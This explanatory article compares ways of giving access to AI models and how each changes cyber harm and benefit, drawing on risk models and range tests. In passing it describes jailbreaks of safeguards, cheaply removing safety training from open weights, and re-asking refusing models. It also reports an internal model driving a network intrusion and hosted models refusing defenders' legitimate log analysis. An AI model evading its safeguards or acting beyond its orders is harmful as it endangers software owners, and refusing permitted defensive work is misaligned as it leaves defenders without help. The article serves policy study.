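# How access to an AI model changes the harm and benefit it produces

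## Ways of giving access to an AI model

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide who may use it and on what terms. It can keep the model for its own staff. It can give access to a few organisations after checking who they are and what they want it for, or sell access to anyone through an app while the model stays on the company's servers. Or it can publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download a copy and run it. Each of these arrangements is an access mode, which determines who can use the model, in what form, and with what limits and oversight. The choice matters because a skill that helps one person often lets another do damage, and an arrangement often endangers people other than those who benefit from it.

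A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading private files. People search for vulnerabilities in much the same way whether they want to repair them or use them to break in.

### One skill under four access modes

Under internal use, only the company that built the model runs it. Its engineers can look for flaws in their own code and in other people's, and they learn what the model can do before anyone else. Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that people outside the company may not know such a model exists and cannot study it. They get repairs only if the company shares what it finds, but they could still be harmed if someone steals the model or an employee abuses it.

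Vetted access (also called trusted access) is access limited to people or organisations whose identity and purpose the company has checked. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, launched one underlying model under two names. It released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group through Project Glasswing, a programme that supplies cyber models to vetted defenders. Anthropic partly lifted the model's cyber safeguards for this group. These safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to stop harmful use. The arrangement benefits the chosen defenders and everyone who relies on the software they repair, but other defenders face the same attackers without the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) acknowledges that many widely used open-source programs depend on volunteers or non-profit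 foundations with little to spend on security.

That announcement also described an intermediate form of access. Customers of a product called Claude Security can have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. They cannot send requests to Mythos directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit, meaning working code that uses a flaw to break in. Anthropic reasons that the worst risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. That seems right, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

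Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards on. This is hosted access, meaning that people use the model through an app or programming interface while it stays on the provider's servers. Separate AI systems called classifiers read the requests. When a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model by training on its answers, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An ordinary programmer therefore gets nearly everything the model offers, but a security engineer at a small firm gets much less because the classifiers also catch harmless defensive work. Owners of software with unfixed security flaws are at risk if someone finds a jailbreak, a way of getting requests past the safeguards. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug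 bounty without finding one that worked universally, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief trial.

A developer can also publish a model's weights, as the Beijing company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack skills. It refused none of the institute's cyber tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). So within about five months, the small firm and the volunteer maintainer could have roughly what users on the vetted list had in June, run it privately and adapt it to their own code, and so could any criminal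 able to pay for the computing.

| Access mode | Who can use the model | Can users remove the safeguards? | Can the provider see use? | Can the provider withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff of the company that built it | The company decides | Yes, if it monitors its own staff and systems | Yes |
| Vetted access | People and organisations that pass a check | No, but the provider may lift some | Usually | Yes |
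| Hosted access | Anyone with an account, in regions the provider serves | No, though a jailbreak may get round them | Usually | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware or the money to rent it | Yes | No, once a copy runs elsewhere | No |

Some of these cells have exceptions. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the November 2026 version, Anthropic stores users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but lets some vetted customers keep an existing arrangement under which it stores nothing. The cell on removing safeguards from open weights needs no such caveat. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Removing the safeguards may not even be necessary. In the tests reported in AISI's *How Far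 Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, when DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a cyber task, the testers simply asked again.

### Capability and effect

A test score measures a model's capability, which is what it can do under stated conditions, but not its real-world effect. That effect is the harm and benefit that follow from making the model available, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

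"The Last Ones", one of AISI's ranges, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The institute thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network. When AISI reported its July 2026 results, nobody defended its ranges and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The score is a fair measure of how far a model can get in that setting, but whether a real hospital loses its records depends on who aims the model at it, whether staff notice, and whether they had already fixed the flaw.

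The harm from giving access also depends on the attacker's substitutes, which are other ways to get roughly the same capability, such as a rival, stolen or open-weight model. In 2026 someone reported a technique for getting past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic gave the same work to other models. Many weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but it was right to compare Fable 5 with the substitutes. If the result holds, the technique did get past the safeguards but added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do.

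Benefits have the same gap. A human must approve each repair that Claude Security suggests, and finding a flaw protects no one until someone fixes it.

A published score may belong to a version of a model that most people cannot use. Anthropic's November results give Mythos 5.2 a score of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. In June, Anthropic's classifiers, set to block requests outright, had stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyber tests, at least when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Testing the underlying model alone would not have shown the classifiers' effect.

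### Tools, limits, price and region

Four other settings cut across the access modes, and each can change what a user gets from the same weights.

A tool connection links a model to software, files, networks or the internet, so that it can act as well as answer. A model that could otherwise only suggest where a program might have a flaw can run the program, test its guess and try again. Toh and Jain grade autonomy from zero, for a system that only responds to prompts, to four, for one that can acquire resources, start further agents or alter its own deployment. They argue that systems in the top two grades need tighter limits on access even if they are no more capable on other measures.

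A usage limit caps how much a user can run a model, by rate, quota or price. Providers measure use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lyptus Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on offensive cyber tasks with either two million or ten million tokens. The larger allowance raised the length of task the model could manage from 3.1 hours to 10.5, measured by how long a human would need.

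Price determines who can afford those budgets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Open weights are free to download but can be expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, whether a developer has released a model, from access, whether a given person can use it. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model that needed at least $200,000 of graphics chips to run locally. Renting can cost far less. At the prices AISI used in July 2026, a long attack run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. High prices may deter some casual misusers, but they also exclude students and volunteers and do little to deter a well-funded criminal group.

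Region is the least precise of these settings. Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a time in 2026, then restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, with the US government's approval, when export controls on that model ended. A government can also ban the use of a downloaded model, but no provider can switch off the copies.

### From GPT-2 to the gradient of release

Developers were debating access well before their models could hack computer systems. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English prose, but held back the full version because it feared misuse. It released four sizes of the model over nine months, smallest first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, describes this staged approach as a way to allow time between steps to study risks and benefits.

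The studies influenced the decision. Partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish the largest model. Another group, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist positions. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it said that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build such models themselves.

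That result is hard to interpret, because the delay may have helped or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, which had also staged a release, praised the caution but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted "all the fanfare was warranted".

GPT-2 still ended up as a download. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should never hand over the file. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. This requires use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls. Publishing only part of a model is a poor alternative. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot,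 DialoGPT, without the code that produced its text, because its replies were sometimes offensive. Users who found replacement code online had the complete chatbot, and the rest could not generate any text.

Solaiman described the options as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, which adds the training data and everything else. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) likewise calls the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy". Staged release doesn't quite fit the scale, since it is a path through the other levels. It can also fail partway. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

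### Why restricted and public models are hard to compare

Companies restrict their strongest models most, so comparing restricted models with public ones can confuse the effects of access with those of capability. By 2022, Solaiman had observed that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were still 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, and its December tests suggest that the gap has broadly held.

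If Mythos users find more flaws per person than users of an open model, the reason may be that vetting selected better engineers or that the model is stronger. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that other factors vary along with the type of access, so the comparison can't separate their effects from the effect of access itself. The error can go in either direction. A restricted model may look dangerous because it is very capable, or safe because few people have it.

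The kind of access a developer plans to give can also directly change what a model is able to do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber skills before publishing the weights. The Kimi model that matched Mythos 5 had therefore been deliberately weakened, and its score partly reflects Moonshot's precautions.

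Comparing Fable and Mythos comes closer to isolating the effect of access, because they have the same weights but different access. But Anthropic chose the Mythos users, so the two groups of users also differ.

Researchers have several partial solutions to this problem. They can build a formal model, stating their assumptions about each group of users and calculating what a change of access would do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses this method, and in its model, withholding an AI model delays only users who lack substitutes. The conclusions of a formal model depend on the numbers researchers put in. Researchers can also run controlled tests, which keep the AI model fixed and change one setting, such as its tools, token budget or safeguards. These tests isolate the effect of that setting well, but they still measure capability.

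Experimenters can measure the effects of access by assigning it at random, so that people with and without it are alike on average. This works for programmers and for volunteers who agree to read persuasive messages. Researchers cannot ethically give access to people who would use it for crimes such as hacking or burglary, so randomised evidence leans towards benefits and mild harms. Natural experiments use a change that researchers did not arrange, such as a regional ban or a sudden suspension. They show how access affects ordinary behaviour, provided that the people who lost access resemble those who kept it and did not switch unnoticed to a substitute.

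Finally, real deployments produce records of repaired flaws, banned accounts and reported attacks. These records come closest to showing actual harm and benefit, but they seldom include a comparison group. They are scarcest for open-weight models, because no provider logs what people do with their copies.

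## Models of how access changes harm and benefit

To calculate the effect of a release, a formal model needs an estimate of what people could have done without it. Much of the argument over open weights is about that estimate.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) judges a model's release by its marginal risk, which is how much it raises the danger of deliberate misuse above what closed AI models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. For example, a model that explains how a dangerous virus spreads adds little marginal risk if Wikipedia has the same facts.

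Kapoor and colleagues gave six steps for estimating how much risk the release of an open model adds. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes how much of that harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the release adds to the harm, judges how easily people could defend against the addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though the studies weren't necessarily wrong.

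In the same paper, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in one case and considerable in another. The low-risk case was using AI to search for software vulnerabilities. Hackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until it breaks, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this work. A hosted model was not obviously safer either, since its provider would struggle to tell a criminal looking for flaws from an engineer doing the same. The other case was making fake sexual images of someone without their consent. Photoshop had long made this possible, but open image models let people without any skill do it to a specific person, sometimes on a phone.

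The conclusion about vulnerabilities depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on stronger models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but AI models can now complete entire simulated intrusions. The estimate therefore needs redoing, although the method still works.

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss open-weight models, it compared them with rival open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, and with closed models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company emphasized the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology, because a developer can do little once the weights are out. Most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI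 Risk Management Framework* (2026).

A serious objection to approving releases by their marginal risk is that small increases compound. If ten releases each raise the total risk by 5% over the one before, each looks tolerable, but together they raise it by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of this compounding, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it a "boiling frog" dynamic, made worse because companies share no common baseline. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, had already objected to researchers who excuse a risky publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make.

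Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one release changes. But a developer that treats low marginal risk as permission to release also needs a limit on total risk. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that their marginal risk framework has no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model or the downsides of not releasing it.

### Expected harm in dollars

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put a number on the harm. AI companies each set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, in wording that outsiders can't easily compare, so the paper converts them into one unit. For cybercrime the unit is dollars of expected harm per year, calculated separately for each kind of attack:

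expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. Anterola and colleagues divide that cost among ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attacker, from low-skill criminals to states. They then estimate how much attackers would add to it if anyone could use Claude Mythos Preview, the April 2026 predecessor of Mythos 5, through public hosted access.

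The baseline for phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. With the AI model, criminals make 20% more attempts, and 12% of the extra ones succeed, which adds $19.2 billion of harm (16 million × 0.12 × $10,000). For ransomware against large companies, the paper assumes 5,000 extra attempts, a 60% success rate and $4 million per success, which adds $12 billion. The 60% is the share of runs in which Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated corporate attack. All ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion a year.

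To compare access modes, Anterola and colleagues multiply each tier's harm by an exposure factor, *s*. This is the harm expected under one access mode divided by the harm under public hosted access, so public hosted access has a factor of 1. It has five parts:

*s* = *A* × *C* × *T* × *D* + *L*

- *A* is actor access: how far attackers of that kind can get hold of the model at all.
- *C* is capability retention: how much of the model's ability they can still use.
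- *T* is throughput: how much they can run it.
- *D* is detection failure: how far their activity escapes notice.
- *L* is leakage: exposure that bypasses the other controls, for example through stolen weights.

The first four factors multiply because an attacker has to get past every one of them. Leakage is a separate term because a thief with a copy of the weights doesn't have to get past any of them.

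Under vetted access, the factor varies widely between tiers. The paper sets *A* at 0.01 for low-skill criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and near 1 for state agencies, which can pose as legitimate customers. If leakage is negligible, the published factors imply that the other three parts together come to about a tenth for both groups.

| Attackers | Added harm per year, public hosted access | Factor under vetted access | Added harm per year, vetted access |
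|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: phishing and common malware | $26.40 billion | 0.001 | $0.026 billion |
| Tier 2: email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $23.25 billion | 0.005 | $0.116 billion |
| Tier 3: ransomware and data theft at large firms | $18.00 billion | 0.009 | $0.162 billion |
| Tier 4: attacks through unknown flaws or suppliers | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $0.011 billion |
| Tier 5: attacks on infrastructure or whole countries | $0.01 billion | 0.090 | $0.001 billion |

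The total under vetted access, in billions, is therefore 26.40 × 0.001 + 23.25 × 0.005 + 18.00 × 0.009 + 0.24 × 0.045 ≈ 0.32. This leaves out the top tier, which adds almost nothing. Vetting also changes who does the harm. Phishers and malware users cause 39% of it under public access but only 8% under vetted access, when the groups that attack large firms cause about half.

Open weights get a factor of 2 for every tier, which doubles the figure for public access to $135.8 billion. Hosted access with stronger safety filters gets factors between 0.45 and 0.60, for a total of $39.3 billion. The total for internal use is less than $10 million.

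Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the property damage at which an incident counts as catastrophic under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. To keep the expected harm below that, an access mode can let through at most about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of the public exposure. The comparison is loose because the law concerns a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The researchers use it only as an order of magnitude.

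Vetted access narrowly passes this test because $0.32 billion is about 0.5% of the public total, but it would fail if the factor for tier 3 were 0.05 instead of 0.009. That could happen if a few ransomware groups gained access through front companies or stolen accounts.

### How much the dollar figures can bear

The exposure factors are assumptions, and the paper calls them "uncited author priors". The calculation therefore shows how well vetting would have to work, but not whether it does. This is still useful because an auditor can test a claim that a company's checks keep out 98.5% of the exposure.

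Low-skill, high-volume crime accounts for most of the added harm. The first two tiers make up 73% of the $67.9 billion, but Anterola and colleagues adjusted the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the dominance of small crime is, in their words, "a modelling choice". They also estimate that an older model, which never completed the simulated attack, would add about $49.9 billion of harm, so little of the total is specific to Mythos. By the standard of Kapoor and colleagues, the marginal risk of public access to Mythos is the remaining $18 billion, all of it in tier 3. With the older model as the baseline, the exposure target loosens from 1.5% to about 5.6%.

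The $18 billion estimate is also unreliable because it treats success on a range without defenders as success against a real company. Elsewhere, the authors multiply together the chances of getting through each stage of such an attack and get 8.4% instead of 60%, a discrepancy they don't resolve. Using 8.4% in their formula cuts the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. If cybercrime also costs only $100 billion a year, the low end of their starting estimate, the result falls to about $0.5 billion, which is below the benchmark. Their firmest conclusion, that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of estimates, depends on counting harm that weaker models already make possible.

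Other omissions make the estimate of harm too low. The calculation applies the higher success rate only to extra attacks, so it leaves out any help AI gives to criminals who would have attacked anyway. If their phishing also succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, that would add another $16 billion. A fully automated attacker could also make far more attempts than the calculation allows for.

The calculation includes no benefit to defenders from AI. To test this, Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI-assisted defence cancels half of the added low-skill crime, which lowers the total to $43.1 billion. If it cancels all of that crime, the total is still about $18.25 billion.

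The model's estimate of harm from internal use is near zero because it counts only misuse by insiders, compromise of the company's systems and theft of the weights. It leaves out harm that the company's own AI agents do while following orders or exceeding them. This omission matters because, as Commey recounts, OpenAI's investigation of a July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, identified an internal-only research model as the intrusion's main driver.

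### Disclosure timing before AI

The dollar calculation leaves out changes over time and repairs. Economists have long included both in their models of software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw faces a choice similar to an AI developer's. Publishing the flaw alerts users and attackers at the same time, while keeping it secret leaves it unfixed.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public-spirited planner who decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a software company that decides when to release a repair. Without pressure, the company typically takes longer than is good for society, so the planner shortens the secret period to speed up the repair. Giving the company more time doesn't reliably produce a better repair. In one extension, some users can protect themselves with a temporary workaround, which lets the planner disclose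 sooner. The workaround can still raise the total cost to society, because the users who have it impose losses on those who don't. Giving well-resourced defenders early access to an AI model could have a similar side effect.

People who find a software flaw today usually give the company 90 days to repair it before they publish it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions that make such a delay useful: attackers must not already know the flaw, the company must repair it before someone else rediscovers it, and users must install the published repair faster than attackers can work backwards from it to an exploit. AI makes all three harder to meet. Many people can now find the same flaw cheaply, and the time from repair to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

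The case for keeping software flaws secret is weaker when hackers can easily find them. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models disclosure as a game between software companies, their users and a hacker. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily find unknown flaws. Secrecy then does little to hinder the hacker, while users need to know that they should install the update.

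This does not apply to every AI capability. Shevlane and Dafoe compared fields by whether a defence exists and how easily it spreads. Software is relatively easy to defend, because a company can often write a repair in weeks and send it out automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. AI that imitates people looks more like the lock. Criminals have already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. A release that helps defenders find software flaws may therefore do nothing to protect the targets of fraud or propaganda.

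Shevlane and Dafoe also argued that a publication most helps attackers of intermediate skill, who fall in what they call a "Goldilocks zone". Very skilled attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves, and very unskilled ones can't use it. Their analysis concerned research papers. A finished AI model extends this zone to less skilled attackers, because using a model takes much less skill than applying a paper.

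### Who restriction delays

Commey models mathematically what attackers would have obtained anyway, despite restrictions on an AI model. People who can't use the restricted model look for a substitute. They may steal its weights, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. In the illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years. Defenders, meaning the many scattered maintainers and organisations that protect software, have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years.

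The first proposition adds up the time each group has the capability, discounting later years at a rate ρ. A group under restriction gets λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted time it would have had with access from the first day, where λ is the rate at which it finds substitutes. With ρ at 0.35, this share is 73% for attackers and 67% for defenders. The share rises with λ, so restriction favours sophisticated attackers exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

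A second proposition gives how much immediate release would add for a group by a chosen date *t*. The amount is *q*e^(−λ*t*), where *q* is the usefulness of the capability and e^(−λ*t*) is the probability that the group would still lack it at that date without the release. If the capability is equally useful to both groups, release has added 0.50 for defenders and 0.39 for sophisticated attackers after one year.

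The developer may still have reason not to release the model. Commey includes a third group, opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money and hardly any way to get a substitute. Their λ is close to zero, so release gives them almost the full 1.0, twice what it gives defenders. Attackers may also get more use out of the same model. If λ is 2 for sophisticated attackers and 0.5 for defenders, but the model is five times as useful for attack, release adds 0.68 for the attackers and 0.61 for the defenders. Sometimes defenders can get a substitute faster than attackers can, which reduces what they gain from release. The developer also can't recall published weights if release turns out to be a mistake.

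The third proposition states when faster substitution by attackers does make broad release better than restriction. Let θ be the net loss from release if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the model from the start. When θ lies between 0 and 1, release is better once the rate at which these attackers find substitutes exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ). With θ at 0.6 and ρ at 0.35, that threshold is 0.525, so release is better if attackers would find a substitute in less than about 1.9 years on average. Outside that range, the rate doesn't affect which policy is better. Restriction is better if there is enough opportunistic crime, and release is better if everyday benefits are large enough. Under a fourth proposition, the threshold is lower when a larger group of defenders does more useful work, provided that release actually brings in more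 defenders.

Commey's case for release is strongest where sophisticated attackers do most of the damage, since they will get the capability anyway. But in the dollar calculation by Anterola and colleagues, most of the damage comes from the low-skill criminals whom Commey expects release to help most. The conflict is smaller if those criminals already have AI good enough for phishing, as the $49.9 billion figure for an older model suggests. It is still unclear whether a stronger model would let them do something new, such as break into large companies.

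### The defenders' head start

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This helps only if the defenders finish installing real protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a yearly rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of a head start is

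μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the term in brackets is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

With μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 and a six-month window (τ = 0.5), the probability is about 0.60. Defenders need about five months on average and attackers more than a year, so even an unlimited window would raise the probability only to 0.72. With μ = 0.5, λ = 4 and a full year, the probability is about 0.11. Defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so a longer window would hardly help. It is therefore hard to judge the effect of a head start from its announced length without knowing how fast defenders and attackers work.

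A deployment rate of 2.5 may be too high. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, found that the median time from reporting a flaw to releasing a repair stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. That corresponds to a rate of 2.1 to 2.6 in the formula, without counting the time it takes to install the repair. The attackers' rate of 0.95 may be too low, because an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on new cyber ranges after about five months. If five months were the attackers' average wait, λ would be 2.4 and the chance of a head start in six months would fall from 0.60 to about 0.47. This is only a rough check, because attackers may not have a working substitute as soon as a matching model is released.

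Landolt and colleagues conclude more confidently that early access helps defenders. In their game, an AI developer chooses how long defenders have the model to themselves, and then a defender and an attacker race over a set of flaws. The defender must find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the shipped repair. Because the attacker's route is shorter, giving both sides the same better model doesn't help the defender and can hurt. The defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker. Early access provides that advantage, whereas public release gives both sides the new model and a complete embargo leaves both with the old one.

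The result depends on the attacker staying one generation behind for the whole window, and Commey's formula shows that this condition can easily fail. Landolt and colleagues also got their capability figures by polling a panel of language models with a method designed for human experts. Their argument about the gap is convincing, but they have little evidence for their estimate of how much a window is worth.

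### Four policies compared

Commey compares four policies for access to an AI model by adding up their discounted benefits and harms. The first keeps access controlled, through hosting or vetting. The second gives the model to selected defenders and later publishes the weights with safeguards. The other two publish the weights at once, either with safeguards or with very few restrictions. A skilled user can strip safeguards from open weights, but Commey still gives the safeguards some value because they deter casual misusers. In the baseline, Commey assumes that safeguards stop 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%.

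At the baseline values, early access for defenders ranks first, with a best window of 1.72 years. Safeguarded open weights rank a close second, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. The 1.72-year window is near the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so its length isn't a recommendation.

Because the inputs are guesses, Commey varied 13 of them across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages describe only the combinations Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities. Narrower bounds on the inputs reduce the share for controlled access to 7.7%, while wider bounds raise it to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Which policy is best therefore depends on which assumptions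 count as plausible.

Controlled access ranks first in 25.3% of combinations when attackers find substitutes slowest and in 12.9% when they find them fastest. Opportunistic misuse has a much larger effect, raising the share from 2.5% at its lowest levels to 38.2% at its highest. The ranking therefore depends less on the speed of sophisticated attackers, which gives the paper its title, than on the number of unskilled people whom release would enable.

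Commey's assumptions about benefits also strongly affect the results. Raising the benefits of wider access, such as privacy, competition and local control, cuts controlled access's share of wins from 31.5% to 6.5%. The baseline gives controlled access a yearly benefit of 0.08, safeguarded open weights 0.34 and minimally restricted weights 0.40. The tests change the size of these differences but never reverse them. Someone who believes that an ordinary hosted account already delivers most of a model's value would start from different numbers, and would probably find that controlled access wins more often.

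### What researchers would have to measure

The first quantity needed is the time each group takes to get an adequate substitute. Release dates are a poor guide to that time. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model eleven days after opening hosted access in July 2026, but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which few small defenders have. Commey proposes recording four dates for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights and the day each group could actually use it.

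Researchers would also need to know how long defenders take to get from first access to installed protection, and what share of exposed systems the chosen defenders cover. They would also need to know how much protection a thousandth defender would add. Many maintainers know their own software better than any central team, so they could add a lot, but they may never act on what a model finds.

Researchers know least about low-skill attackers. The models depend on how many people would attack only because a capable AI model had become easy to get, and on how much damage those people would do. Surveys of crime victims, insurance claims and ransomware payment records could provide estimates to replace the attack volumes that Anterola and colleagues assumed.

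Companies hold much of the evidence on exposure. An auditor would need to know how often identity checks admit the wrong person, how often jailbreaks work, how many accounts criminals take over, how much misuse the company's monitoring misses and how well the company protects its weights. The auditor would need this information for each kind of attacker, because a check that stops a casual fraudster may not stop a state.

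The last quantity is how much safeguards hinder defenders. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face asked commercial hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack code, so the company finished the work with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran itself. Nobody has measured how often such refusals happen, or how long defenders wait for a provider to lift one.

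## Cyber tests that change a model's tools, budget or safeguards

Anterola and colleagues based their 60% success rate for ransomware on only ten runs of The Last Ones, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. The rate also applies only to the conditions of that test, in which Claude Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens, started inside the network and faced no defenders. Controlled tests that change one such condition show how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the conditions under which someone uses it.

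### How an agent works through a cyber range

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each task tests one skill, but a real intrusion takes many steps in a row. A cyber range tests the whole sequence. AISI builds its ranges from machines, services and vulnerabilities, arranged so that exploiting one vulnerability opens the way to the next.

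The AI model works through a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The model reads its goal, writes a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it succeeds or runs out of tokens. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of commands and results gets too long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary that the model writes.

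The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate network, starts with a survey of the network and ends with control of all of it. AISI counts the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reach the end. It tells the model when it has finished but gives no sign of partial progress. These are the results for models released up to April 2026, from AISI and from the table that Anterola and colleagues compiled:

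| Model | Released | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |

The rows aren't fully comparable. GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens per run, and AISI gave Opus 4.5 the full 100 million in only five runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two Mythos results also come from different versions of the model. The rise from three to six may therefore reflect further training as well as luck.

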